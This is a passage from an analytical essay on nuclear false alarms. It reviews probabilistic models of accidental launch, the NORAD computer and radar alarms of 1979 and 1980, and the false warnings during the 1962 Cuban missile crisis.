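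The formula treats the choice as now or never, which makes launching look better than it is. If a few minutes remain, the leader can wait for the second sensor. In the example, its reading would change the probability that the alarm is real from 29% to either 97.5% or 2%. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model includes the option to wait. At each step, the analyst compares the benefit of more information with the time that the response needs. They designed the model to describe how intelligence analysts should reason, so it is not evidence that officers reason this way in a crisis.

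### Counting the same tension twice

Under Bayes' rule, a crisis should affect how officers judge an alarm only once, through the prior. Suppose they set the crisis prior at one in 10,000 because intelligence suggests an attack might be coming. A satellite alarm raises the probability to 29%. If they then treat the same intelligence as a second sensor that agrees with the first, the probability rises to 97.5%, exactly as if a radar had tracked the missiles, although they have learned nothing new.

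NORAD's rule did not necessarily involve this error, because a commander who began with a calm-time prior and then added the intelligence would have counted the intelligence once. The danger was further up the chain of command, where a president who had been dealing with a crisis for a week would already have expected the worst. If he then heard that NORAD had high confidence in an attack, he might have treated this as independent evidence, without realising that half of the evidence behind that confidence came from the crisis itself.

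A false alarm can provoke events that seem to confirm it. An essay from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a false alarm that leads one country to raise its readiness while officers check the data. The other country notices and takes precautions, which the first country sees as confirmation of the alarm. Officers can guard against this by checking whether the adversary moved before or after the alarm, but they may not have time.

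Higher tension can also justify more concern. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how each side's fear of the other's fear might multiply a small initial chance of attack, and whether this could happen between two rational players. An adversary who fears being struck first may be more likely to strike, and the prior probability of attack should reflect that. This fear does not make a faulty radar more reliable, and it does not justify a lower threshold for launching unless it also changes the consequences of launching or waiting.

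### How often two sensors would err together

Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, wrote the study as her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. She laid out the warning process as a timeline and asked how long it would take, assuming peacetime conditions, for the United States to have a false alarm bad enough to start a war. On her timeline, the president would have 14 to 21 minutes to decide in a land-based attack and zero to three minutes in a submarine attack. The upper figures allow three minutes to carry out a launch order. She thought six minutes more realistic, to allow for "shock, confusion, dismay, denial" among the people receiving it.

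Marsh estimated the risk of accidental war under a launch-on-warning policy that relied on one kind of sensor. She treated the six serious false alarms between 1978 and 1980 as one a year, though her table covers seven years, so the rate was slightly lower. If the president launched on the first such alarm, the expected wait for an accidental war would be one year. She stressed that this was a lower bound, because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade him.

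Under launch on warning with two-sensor confirmation, a mistaken launch would require two false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to launch. With a missile flight time of 30 minutes, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. Marsh concluded that this would happen about once in 19,467 years, or once in about 58,400 years for submarine-launched missiles. She argued that the true interval should be longer because both alarms might come from the same kind of sensor, and because their launch and impact points would also have to match.

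These figures depend on the two systems failing independently. If only one false alarm in a hundred came from a fault that affected both, the expected wait would fall from more than 19,000 years to about 100. Some of the false alarms Marsh counted came from computers rather than sensors, so a shared fault was a real possibility. Her answer was that operators at the sensor sites could report that they saw nothing, as they had done in those cases. But then the protection comes from people checking the original data, and her calculation provides little evidence of how well they would do it under pressure.

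If the false-alarm rate doubled in a crisis, the rate of coincidences would quadruple, because both alarms would become more frequent. The two-of-three rule would matter even more, because it would remove the need for a coincidence. At a rate of one serious false alarm a year, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis is about 8%.

### False alarms in a long crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated that a country that had adopted launch on warning would have about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack during a lengthy crisis. They also found evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into that posture in a serious crisis, because without it there would be almost no time to decide.

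Much of the gap between 8% and 50% probably comes from what each author counts as an alarm. Marsh counted only the alarms that led to a Threat Assessment Conference. An earlier study by Crissey and Sennott used Missile Display Conferences on possible threats, which were far more common, and assumed that a conference that ran past the deadline would lead to automatic retaliation. Marsh objected that this left out how NORAD made decisions. She made the same complaint about a model by Bernard Bereanu, in which an American alarm set off an American launch, which set off the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch, and no human could stop the sequence.

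Barrett and colleagues later adapted the timing model from Marsh and from Wallace, Crissey and Sennott in a way that shows why the deadline matters so much. If officers need y minutes on average to resolve a detection, the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). Barrett and colleagues put the most likely average at 3.5 minutes. With that average, and the decision times for launch based on one kind of sensor, the chance that an apparent attack on the United States remains unresolved at the deadline is 0.3% for a land-based attack and 40% for a submarine attack.

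The median in NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 was 149 conferences a year on possible threats. At that rate, a 30-day crisis would have about 12. If half of them looked like submarine attacks, officers would have two or three still unresolved when time ran out. A 50% chance of one dangerous alarm is therefore not an extreme estimate if every unresolved conference counts as a warning.

The real disagreement is over whether it would count. Marsh was right that most of these conferences ended without involving the president, but she was describing peacetime. Blair's account of NORAD treating unexplained sensor outages as hostile in a crisis gives some support to the more pessimistic assumption. The 50% also refers only to the alarm. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely a crisis was, and a leader could still refuse to launch after an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

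### A model that includes calm and crisis

Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must happen together for a system to fail. In calm times, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it passes through all three levels of conference and a leader then decides to launch. In a crisis, the alarm can also reach the leader through an unresolved Missile Display Conference. The model assumes that launch on warning requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor in calm times but only one in a crisis.

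To get the annual rate, they multiplied the rate of each kind of false alarm by the probability of each further step, then added the results. They ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges, because they did not trust any single value. For the yearly chance of a crisis, they used a range from zero to 6%, with 2% most likely. The 2% counts the Cuban missile crisis as the only such crisis in 50 years. They assumed each crisis lasted between 13 and 30 days.

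The table gives their results as annual probabilities. In the second column, leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times, so all the risk comes from crises.

| Result | Launch possible in calm and crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

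On the mean figures, crises account for about half of the total risk, even though the average inputs put the two countries in crisis for only about 14 hours a year. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm in this model. Decision time explains part of the difference. Moving the submarines away gives officers longer to resolve a detection. This cuts the median risk to a third of its original level if launches are possible at any time, and to a tenth if they are possible only in a crisis.

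The same figures imply roughly four mistaken launches for every ten crises, although rounding makes that number very uncertain. The number seems high, largely because of the assumption about what leaders would do.

### The guess about leaders

Barrett and colleagues assume that the probability of a leader launching after a Missile Attack Conference during a crisis could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and an average of 50%. They did this because they could find no case that seemed applicable.

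For calm times, Barrett and colleagues had one case, the 1995 launch of a Norwegian research rocket, after which Russia's leaders did not retaliate. Combining that case with the same starting assumption gives lower launch probabilities more weight and brings the average down to about 33%. Leaders are therefore more likely to launch in a crisis in this model, but only because it includes one case for calm times and none for a crisis. If historians found one crisis in which a leader received such an alarm and held back, the average for a crisis would also fall to about 33%.

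Leaders may well be more willing to launch in a crisis. Barrett's later RAND report describes the higher risk as "generally assumed", and the 2013 study cites Blair for the same expectation. But the model does not test this assumption or include the possibility that a crisis makes leaders more careful because they understand the consequences of a mistake.

Another doubtful assumption is that Soviet and Russian procedures work like American ones. In the model, each country is equally likely to receive a false alarm, and both might launch before impact. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, at least half of the modelled risk for the Soviet period would disappear. The case is less clear for Russia today.

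Barrett and colleagues also assume that false alarms occur at random and are no more frequent in a crisis. If military activity sets off more alarms, this assumption probably makes crises look safer than they are. The alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, and NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They think they may have overestimated some individual probabilities but could still have underestimated the total, because they left out many ways the system might fail.

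History provides only a weak check on estimates of the probability of a mistaken nuclear war. If the warning systems have worked in much the same way since 1975, the 37 years without such a war after that date are enough to reject an annual probability above about 8%, but not to distinguish 2% from 0.02%. Extending the count to 2026 lowers the limit only to about 6%. *What Are the Odds* (2013) makes the general point that classical statistics are of little help with so few data, and uses Bayesian methods instead. Those methods can work with less evidence, but the answer then depends more on the starting assumptions.

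Martin Hellman, who applies engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, put the chance of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year, close to the median of 0.9% that Barrett and colleagues found for false alarms alone. This agreement gives little support to either estimate, because Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the frequency of crises from Hellman. The estimates also cover different things, and if false alarms alone account for 0.9%, Hellman's total leaves almost nothing for every other cause of war.

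Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that published estimates differ so widely that even getting the order of magnitude right could improve the debate. Baum and Barrett, who co-wrote the 2013 study, have since become more cautious about giving numbers. In 2018, they and Robert de Neufville built a broader model that covers 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, and collected 60 historical incidents to go with it. They declined to calculate a probability because it would have required "considerable guesswork". They would have needed to know how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that.

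## NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are easier to judge than most because the government has declassified much of what officials wrote about them at the time. They also provide a baseline for comparison with a nuclear crisis. Relations with the Soviet Union were strained in November 1979 and worse by June 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, but neither country was threatening the other with nuclear war.

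### How often alarms occurred

Published counts of the warning conferences look contradictory. Podvig gives about 1,500 to 2,000 a year, while NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 range from 43 to 255. The larger number covers all Missile Display Conferences, including those that officers held because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor. The smaller one covers only conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater give both kinds of count:

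| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat | 78 | 69 |

The two sets of figures are compatible, since 78 falls within the range of 43 to 255, and so does 69 in half a year, which is a rate of 138 a year. Podvig's range is too low for 1980, when officers had already held more than 2,200 conferences by the end of June.

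The routine counts leave out faults inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD told the senators that this equipment might send false information two or three times a year. It kept no record of these cases until June 1980, so nobody can say how often officers had dismissed similar alarms before the ones that month.

*Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978) gives a much smaller count. In it, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. He probably meant only those serious enough for NORAD's commander to assess formally.

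### A single radar in October 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre brought Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, into a Threat Assessment Conference. Odom described the call to Brzezinski later that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating "we have high confidence in the system", and Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

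Technically, the Pentagon duty officer should then have opened a "NUCFLASH" call to Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General Jones. He considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The object turned out to be a rocket body falling out of orbit.

NORAD's use of "high confidence" is odd, because Barrett and colleagues say that more than one radar system had to confirm a detection before NORAD used that term. It may have meant only that the radar was working properly. Odom mentions that a few weeks earlier another radar had accurately reported a track with high confidence, but that the object was again space debris. A working sensor can track an object correctly while its operators misidentify it.

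The Threat Assessment Conference of March 1980 also concerned real objects, four submarine missiles that Soviet forces had launched near the Kuril Islands in training. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the area one of them might have reached included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### 9 November 1979

The alarm of 9 November 1979 began with a test of new warning software at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test used hundreds of artificial launch messages to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that some of this data reached the live displays and stayed there for three minutes.

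Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many later accounts repeat the claim. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. Test software was running on NORAD's main warning computers, and its output "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but was turned down for lack of funds.

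*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the displayed test data had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same picture appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local fault.

Brown's report to Carter, attached to Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, is the best account of what happened next. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that could not have occurred in a real mass attack, and officers at NORAD began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have tracked them detected nothing.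 Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment.

By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his version is more credible because he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the event, and Carter could check what he said. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says only that the control centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning.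 That is compatible with Brown's account, since a warning is not an order to change readiness.

In a message that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance passed to Carter, reproduced in Vance (1979), Leonid Brezhnev complained that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He added that although the reports blamed a computer, people had made the final decisions. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, took the complaint for the start of a propaganda campaign, and Washington sent a sharp reply. The two governments argued about the incident, but neither treated it as a reason to prepare for war.

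### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The next alarms began with a brief fault on 28 May 1980. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

Six days later the fault returned and lasted much longer. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig reconstructs the night by comparing sources that include the senators' report; *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter; and *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper. The sources disagree on some steps. In the table, which uses Eastern time, Podvig takes the hour from the senators and most of the minutes from NORAD.

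| Time | False data on the displays | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after eighteen seconds | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 02:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | | NORAD declared "all clear" |
| 02:29 | SAC's display cleared at about this time | SAC probably told crews to shut down engines but stay aboard |
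| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer opened a Missile Display Conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 02:49 | | The duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
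| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD issued a formal "no" |
| 02:57 | | The Threat Assessment Conference ended |
| 02:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

The early telephone call appears only in Hart and Goldwater's report. They also put the Pacific take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, but by NORAD's times it came three minutes before the formal "no". In both accounts, the aircraft left more than ten minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. The president's airborne command post did not take off this time. According to a Pentagon fact sheet attached to Brzezinski (1980), it had taxied into position when the senior watch officer saw that the submarine threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays and told it to hold.

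NORAD's screens stayed normal because they received their information by a different route. NORAD could tell the other command posts that the sensors had detected nothing, but it could not see the alarming numbers that those posts were seeing.

### The chip and the test message

The fault was in a device called a multiplexer, which put NORAD's warning data into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent such messages continuously to check that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The 2s appeared in random positions and at random command posts, so one display could show 200 missiles while another showed none.

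This explains numbers such as 200, 220 and 2,020. As Podvig points out, it does not quite explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or a display of six missiles on 6 June. Engineers also had trouble making the suspected chip fail again. When Brown reported this to Carter in July, the president put an exclamation mark beside it. Even so, the chip is the official explanation and probably the right one.

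The design of the test message mattered at least as much as the faulty chip. If the message had reported only the condition of the line, a corrupted digit could not have looked like an attack. NORAD later made this change to the format and added a display that showed its officers what they were sending out.

### The same alarm again on 6 June

After the first alarm, engineers installed software to detect the error if it recurred. NORAD also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The command posts opened a permanent voice line so that officers could quickly tell one another if a display was false.

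On the afternoon of 6 June the fault came back despite the new software. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, while the Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference. NORAD issued its formal "no" about 90 seconds later, and the conference closed within another 30 seconds. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a note from Odom to Brzezinski, records that officers had kept the alarm below the level of a Threat Assessment Conference.

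SAC continued its alert for 13 more minutes. According to NORAD's record, false numbers kept appearing on the displays for the first ten minutes, so SAC seems to have waited for them to stop even though the conference had already established that they were wrong.

According to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, both alarms lasted three minutes before other information showed them to be false. But in the classified record, SAC's alerts ended 33 and 17 minutes after the first false display. Three minutes is close to the time officers needed to recognise the error.

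### Human safeguards or checklists

Brown thought the alarms showed that the computer system was bad but the people were good. He told Carter on 7 June that the situation was "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, but that the human safeguards had worked well. A week later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) wrote that the right people had recognised the false data within two or three minutes, and that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer information.

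He also defended SAC's orders. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, where a surprise attack could not destroy them. Now that the bombers waited on the ground, their crews had to prepare at any warning, however unlikely it was to be real. Starting the engines was still a much smaller step than keeping bombers in the air.

Podvig draws nearly the opposite lesson from the weight that officers gave to the false displays. He argues that neither Missile Display Conference should have taken place, and he finds no reasonable explanation for the Threat Assessment Conference. In his view, the officers were following checklists written on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. The checklists had no instructions for an obvious malfunction, and the officers apparently did not feel free to add any.

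Brown and Podvig are partly answering different questions. Brown asks whether anyone came close to an irreversible step, and the record supports him on that. Podvig asks why it took half an hour to end an alarm that everyone thought was false, and Brown gives no good answer. Hart and Goldwater suggest that the duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig calls "way too generous".

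The timing suggests a less charitable version of the senators' explanation. The conference ended three minutes after NORAD's formal "no" on 3 June and about 30 seconds after it on 6 June. On 3 June NORAD had already said much the same at least twice, but not formally. The duty officer may have believed NORAD but still lacked the answer his procedure required. None of the documents gives his reasons, so this is an inference from the timing, but it fits Podvig's claim that the checklist prolonged the alarm.

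Podvig is less persuasive about the first conference on 3 June. The Pentagon's display had shown no missiles while SAC's did, then showed 200 only two minutes before the duty officer opened the call, so he may have thought this was a new alarm. Duty officers could also depart from their instructions. During the October alarm, Odom thought the rules required a wider call, but the duty officer decided against it.

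Podvig is right that SAC had good reason to distrust its display on 6 June. But a faulty computer does not rule out an attack, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning. Starting engines had little downside and was easy to reverse, but keeping the alert going after the conference had ended is harder to justify.

A handful of cases can't prove Brown's claim of "no chance." In November and June, people caught the error because they could compare the false picture with data from working sensors. The alarms are little evidence of what the same people would have done if the sensors had been wrong too.

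SAC also responded differently to the two alarms, and Brown did not explain why. If his report on November is right, SAC took no action with its bombers when the display showed a convincing mass attack, but started their engines in June in response to numbers that made no sense. Officers may have spotted the error sooner in November, or the instructions may have changed. Relations with Moscow had worsened between the two alarms, but none of these documents connects SAC's orders to that.

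Under the stricter rule that SAC followed after these alarms, it would not raise its posture until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived, according to Budura's paper. On 13 June operations officers held a conference call to make sure that every command understood the new rules. The passage on what they were told is still blacked out in the version of the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the government declassified in January 2025.

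### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these years comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became defense secretary. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was one minute from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blames the false alarm on exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979.

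That date is doubtful. Forden puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning. Officials also faced complaints that they had told no senior leader, but the Archive suggests they may have concealed the call to avoid alarming the public.

The hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better, when SAC's display went from 200 missiles to 2,020 shortly after 02:25. Odom monitored the conference that night and called it "eerie", according to a later National Security Archive headline. But he normally joined when a Threat Assessment Conference was convened, and on 3 June that happened 18 minutes after SAC's display had jumped to 2,020, by which time NORAD had rejected the data. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski discusses the June alarm with Carter and does not mention a call. The October alarm came at about the right hour, but it involved a single missile, and Odom implies in his memorandum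 that nobody had put Brzezinski on the line.

Gates's 1996 book retells what Brzezinski told him and may combine two or more incidents. Some such call probably took place, but his account is weak evidence of how close any of these alarms came to reaching the president. Even in Gates's version, Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling Carter, and the other sensors showed that the alarm was false.

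### What a higher alert level might have changed

None of these alarms happened in a nuclear crisis, so any account of what would have happened in one is inference. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that serious tension with Moscow might have made officials jumpier and led them to launch bombers "or worse". The crisis rules that Blair described allow more specific inferences about each alarm.

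The June alarms might have had less effect than their fame suggests. A corrupted message was not one of the three indications in Blair's two-of-three rule. Even with intelligence pointing to an attack, NORAD would have had only one of the three, and its own screens would still have been clear. The same reasoning applies less strongly to November, because the false picture then appeared at NORAD itself.

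The October alarm looks more dangerous. One radar had tracked a real object and reported it as a missile. The duty officer held back because there was no second radar indication. In a crisis, intelligence could have supplied the second indication, so high confidence would no longer have required another radar. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 raises a similar problem, because during a confrontation officers would have had to decide whether real missiles were part of an exercise.

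In June 1980 engineers responded to the computer fault by looking for a broken part. If war had seemed close, some officers would probably have suspected sabotage, and they would have been less reassured by sensors that detected no missiles.

If SAC had already been at a higher level of alert, with crews sitting in their aircraft, its next precaution would have been to have them taxi or take off, which Soviet observers might have noticed. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one in a chain reaction. A defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

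A crisis could also have helped, because senior officers would have been at their posts instead of asleep and NORAD might have postponed its software test. But the 3 June alarm lasted 32 minutes, about as long as a land-based missile takes to arrive, and by the end the Pentagon's display was showing impacts that had not happened. Taking that long to end the alarm would have been a serious weakness in a crisis, because a president who meant to launch before impact would have had to decide long before then.

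## Alarms during the Cuban missile crisis and the October 1973 alert

In 1979 and 1980, American officers rejected false warnings of an attack by checking them against working sensors. In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, officers watching for a launch from the island had much less to check a warning against. Their improvised warning system was only partly ready and produced at least three false alarms in its first five days.

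The main source on these alarms is Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which used military archives to examine how safely organisations had handled nuclear weapons. Kelly's *Operation Falling Leaves* (2012) reproduces much of what Sagan wrote about the radars. The Air Defense Command, which ran the interceptors and many of the radars, also had historians at work soon after the crisis. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, describes the improvisation in detail and does not always match Sagan's account.

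### Radars turned towards Cuba

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System's radars faced north, so they could not detect a missile coming from Cuba. SAC needed warning of such a launch to get its bombers off the ground. The Air Force set up an emergency system, code-named Falling Leaves, using three radars built for other jobs.

| Radar | Normal job | Ready to watch Cuba | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
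| Moorestown, New Jersey | Tracking objects in space | 24 October | At first, no advance notice of American test launches |
| Laredo, Texas | Tracking objects in space | 28 October | Poorly trained contractor crews, missing spare parts and instructions, no quick and accurate way to test the system |
| Thomasville, Alabama | Detecting aircraft | 30 October | Out of action for more than 16% of the emergency; at first, classified messages took over two hours to arrive |

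Even at full strength, Falling Leaves could not have confirmed an attack with two types of sensor, because all three of its sensors were radars. For its first four days it had only one radar. The operators expected at most five minutes between detecting a missile and its impact in the southern United States. That might have been enough time to save some bombers, but hardly enough for a president to hear a briefing and make a decision.

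### Three false warnings

The official after-action reports mentioned no serious false warnings, but Sagan found at least three in logbooks, unit histories and interviews. The table combines the passages in Kelly with details from Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, a digest that draws heavily on Sagan.

| | 26 October, afternoon | 28 October, about 9 a.m. | 28 October, 5:26 p.m. |
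|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Moorestown | Moorestown | Laredo |
| What the operators saw or reported | An unexpected missile in flight | A missile due to hit 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 | Two possible missiles over Georgia |
| Actual cause | An American Titan II on a test flight | A tape simulating a launch from Cuba, running just as a satellite came over the horizon | A satellite in orbit |
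| What officers believed | For a few minutes, they could not tell whether it was hostile | The operators reported that an attack was under way | NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown and gave it more weight for that reason |
| What ended the alarm | The missile headed south-east, with no predicted impact in the United States | Nothing exploded at the predicted time, and the operators found the cause | No impact had occurred by the time NORAD's commander heard of it |
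| Time left if the attack had been real | Perhaps a minute or two | None | None |

On 26 October the Moorestown crew rejected the alarm on good evidence, before a real attack would have landed. Two days later the same radar site reported an attack, and the alarm ended only after the predicted impact time had passed. NORAD had no other radar to check the report against, because Laredo was not working yet and engineers were still modifying Thomasville.

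If the policy had been to launch on warning from one kind of sensor, someone would have had to decide before 9:02 whether to launch. The report also described the kind of event to which Kennedy had publicly promised to respond. According to *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025), he had announced on 22 October that a Soviet attack on any target in the United States or Latin America would bring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. None of these accounts mentions the report reaching Kennedy.

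The Laredo alarm shows that a second radar can add confusion as well as confirmation. NORAD thought the new station's mistaken report came from the better radar at Moorestown, and Moorestown did not correct it. NORAD eventually gave the report "low credence". By then Nikita Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, which may have made an attack seem less likely, although no account gives this as a reason.

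The crisis helped create each of these faults. Pentagon officials had realised that Soviet or Cuban forces might mistake an American test missile for an attack, so they postponed launches that would have passed over Cuba. Nobody thought to tell the American radar crews about the launches that went ahead. After the Titan II alarm, an Air Force colonel flew to the test range and arranged for advance notice.

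On 28 October the Moorestown crew had no notice of the satellite, because the facility that normally supplied this information had taken on other work for the crisis. Katzenstein writes that its new job was to help warn of a Soviet missile test.

American tests could also have caused a false alarm in Moscow. Early on 26 October the Air Force fired a long-range missile from Vandenberg in California in a routine test, while the other missiles at the base carried nuclear warheads. Phillips calls the test missile a Titan, and Arms Control Wonk (2010) calls it an Atlas. Arms Control Wonk notes that the Soviet Union had no warning satellites in orbit in 1962. Soviet officers therefore could not have misjudged a satellite alarm, but they would also have had less warning of a real attack.

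### The intruder at Duluth

Late on 25 October 1962, a guard at the Duluth Sector Direction Center, an air-defence control centre in Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. McMullen and colleagues report that it was probably a bear. The guard shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which alerted bases across the region.

In Sagan's account, the dangerous part happened at Volk Field in Wisconsin. A wiring mistake there caused the sabotage alarm to sound the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed F-106 interceptors to take off. In Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, Sagan says the pilots started their engines believing that a Soviet attack had occurred. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing. Phillips writes that the aircraft were already starting down the runway. Neither account gives a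 time, but the margin before take-off must have been very small.

McMullen and colleagues give a different account, in which the klaxon went off at Duluth and the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal. As a precaution, the squadron began to "flush" its aircraft, or get them into the air so that an attack could not destroy them on the ground. It recalled them before any took off, and the Air Force later changed the klaxon system at Duluth.

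Part of the disagreement may have arisen because the squadron was based at Duluth but had moved some of its F-106s to Volk on 23 October, so a report about its aircraft could refer to either base. That does not explain why the Air Force changed the klaxon at Duluth. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* quotes Dan Barry, a pilot who waited on the tarmac at Volk that night and remembered "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles". His account supports Sagan on the location, though he gave it 47 years later.

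The two accounts also differ on what people believed. The pilots in Sagan's account were convinced that war had begun, while the officers in the official history did not know what the signal meant and started the aircraft moving as a precaution.

On a normal night, a pilot who heard the klaxon could suppose it was a drill. The pilots at Volk knew there would be no drills during DEFCON 3, so the klaxon seemed to mean a real attack. Cancelling drills during an alert prevents confusion if an attack comes, but it also makes an accidental alarm more convincing.

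The interceptors were armed to shoot down bombers and could not have attacked the Soviet Union. The more immediate danger was to American bombers. SAC bombers had landed at Duluth and other airfields with little or no warning, and the air-defence region lacked complete information about SAC's strike routes until early November. Pilots who thought war had started might have met aircraft they could not identify. Most dispersal bases also had only a single, non-tactical line to their sector headquarters, so the telephone call that stopped the take-off may have depended on one connection.

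### Ordinary faults and false intelligence

Besides the bear, brief losses of communications or commercial power at several sites led to false sabotage alarms, according to McMullen and colleagues. There was no real sabotage in the region. Their account is useful support for Blair's later claim that NORAD treated unexplained outages as hostile in a crisis, because it comes from a separate source and describes what people did.

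Officers could be just as suspicious outside a crisis over Cuba. In November 1961 SAC lost contact with NORAD and all three northern warning radars at once. According to Phillips, SAC had its B-52 crews run their engines until a bomber near Greenland reached the radar sites by radio and reported that no attack had taken place. A motor had overheated at a Colorado relay station that carried all the supposedly independent lines. Tension over Berlin meant that 1961 was not entirely calm, but a complete loss of contact would have worried officers in any year.

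Strategic warning could be false too. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA, had a code for reporting that a Soviet attack was imminent. He was to telephone twice, one minute apart, and blow into the receiver without speaking. On 2 November 1962 the CIA received this signal, unaware that the Soviet authorities had arrested him eleven days earlier. The KGB apparently made the calls, perhaps without knowing what they meant. Under Blair's two-of-three rule, a false signal like this could have helped supply the intelligence indication.

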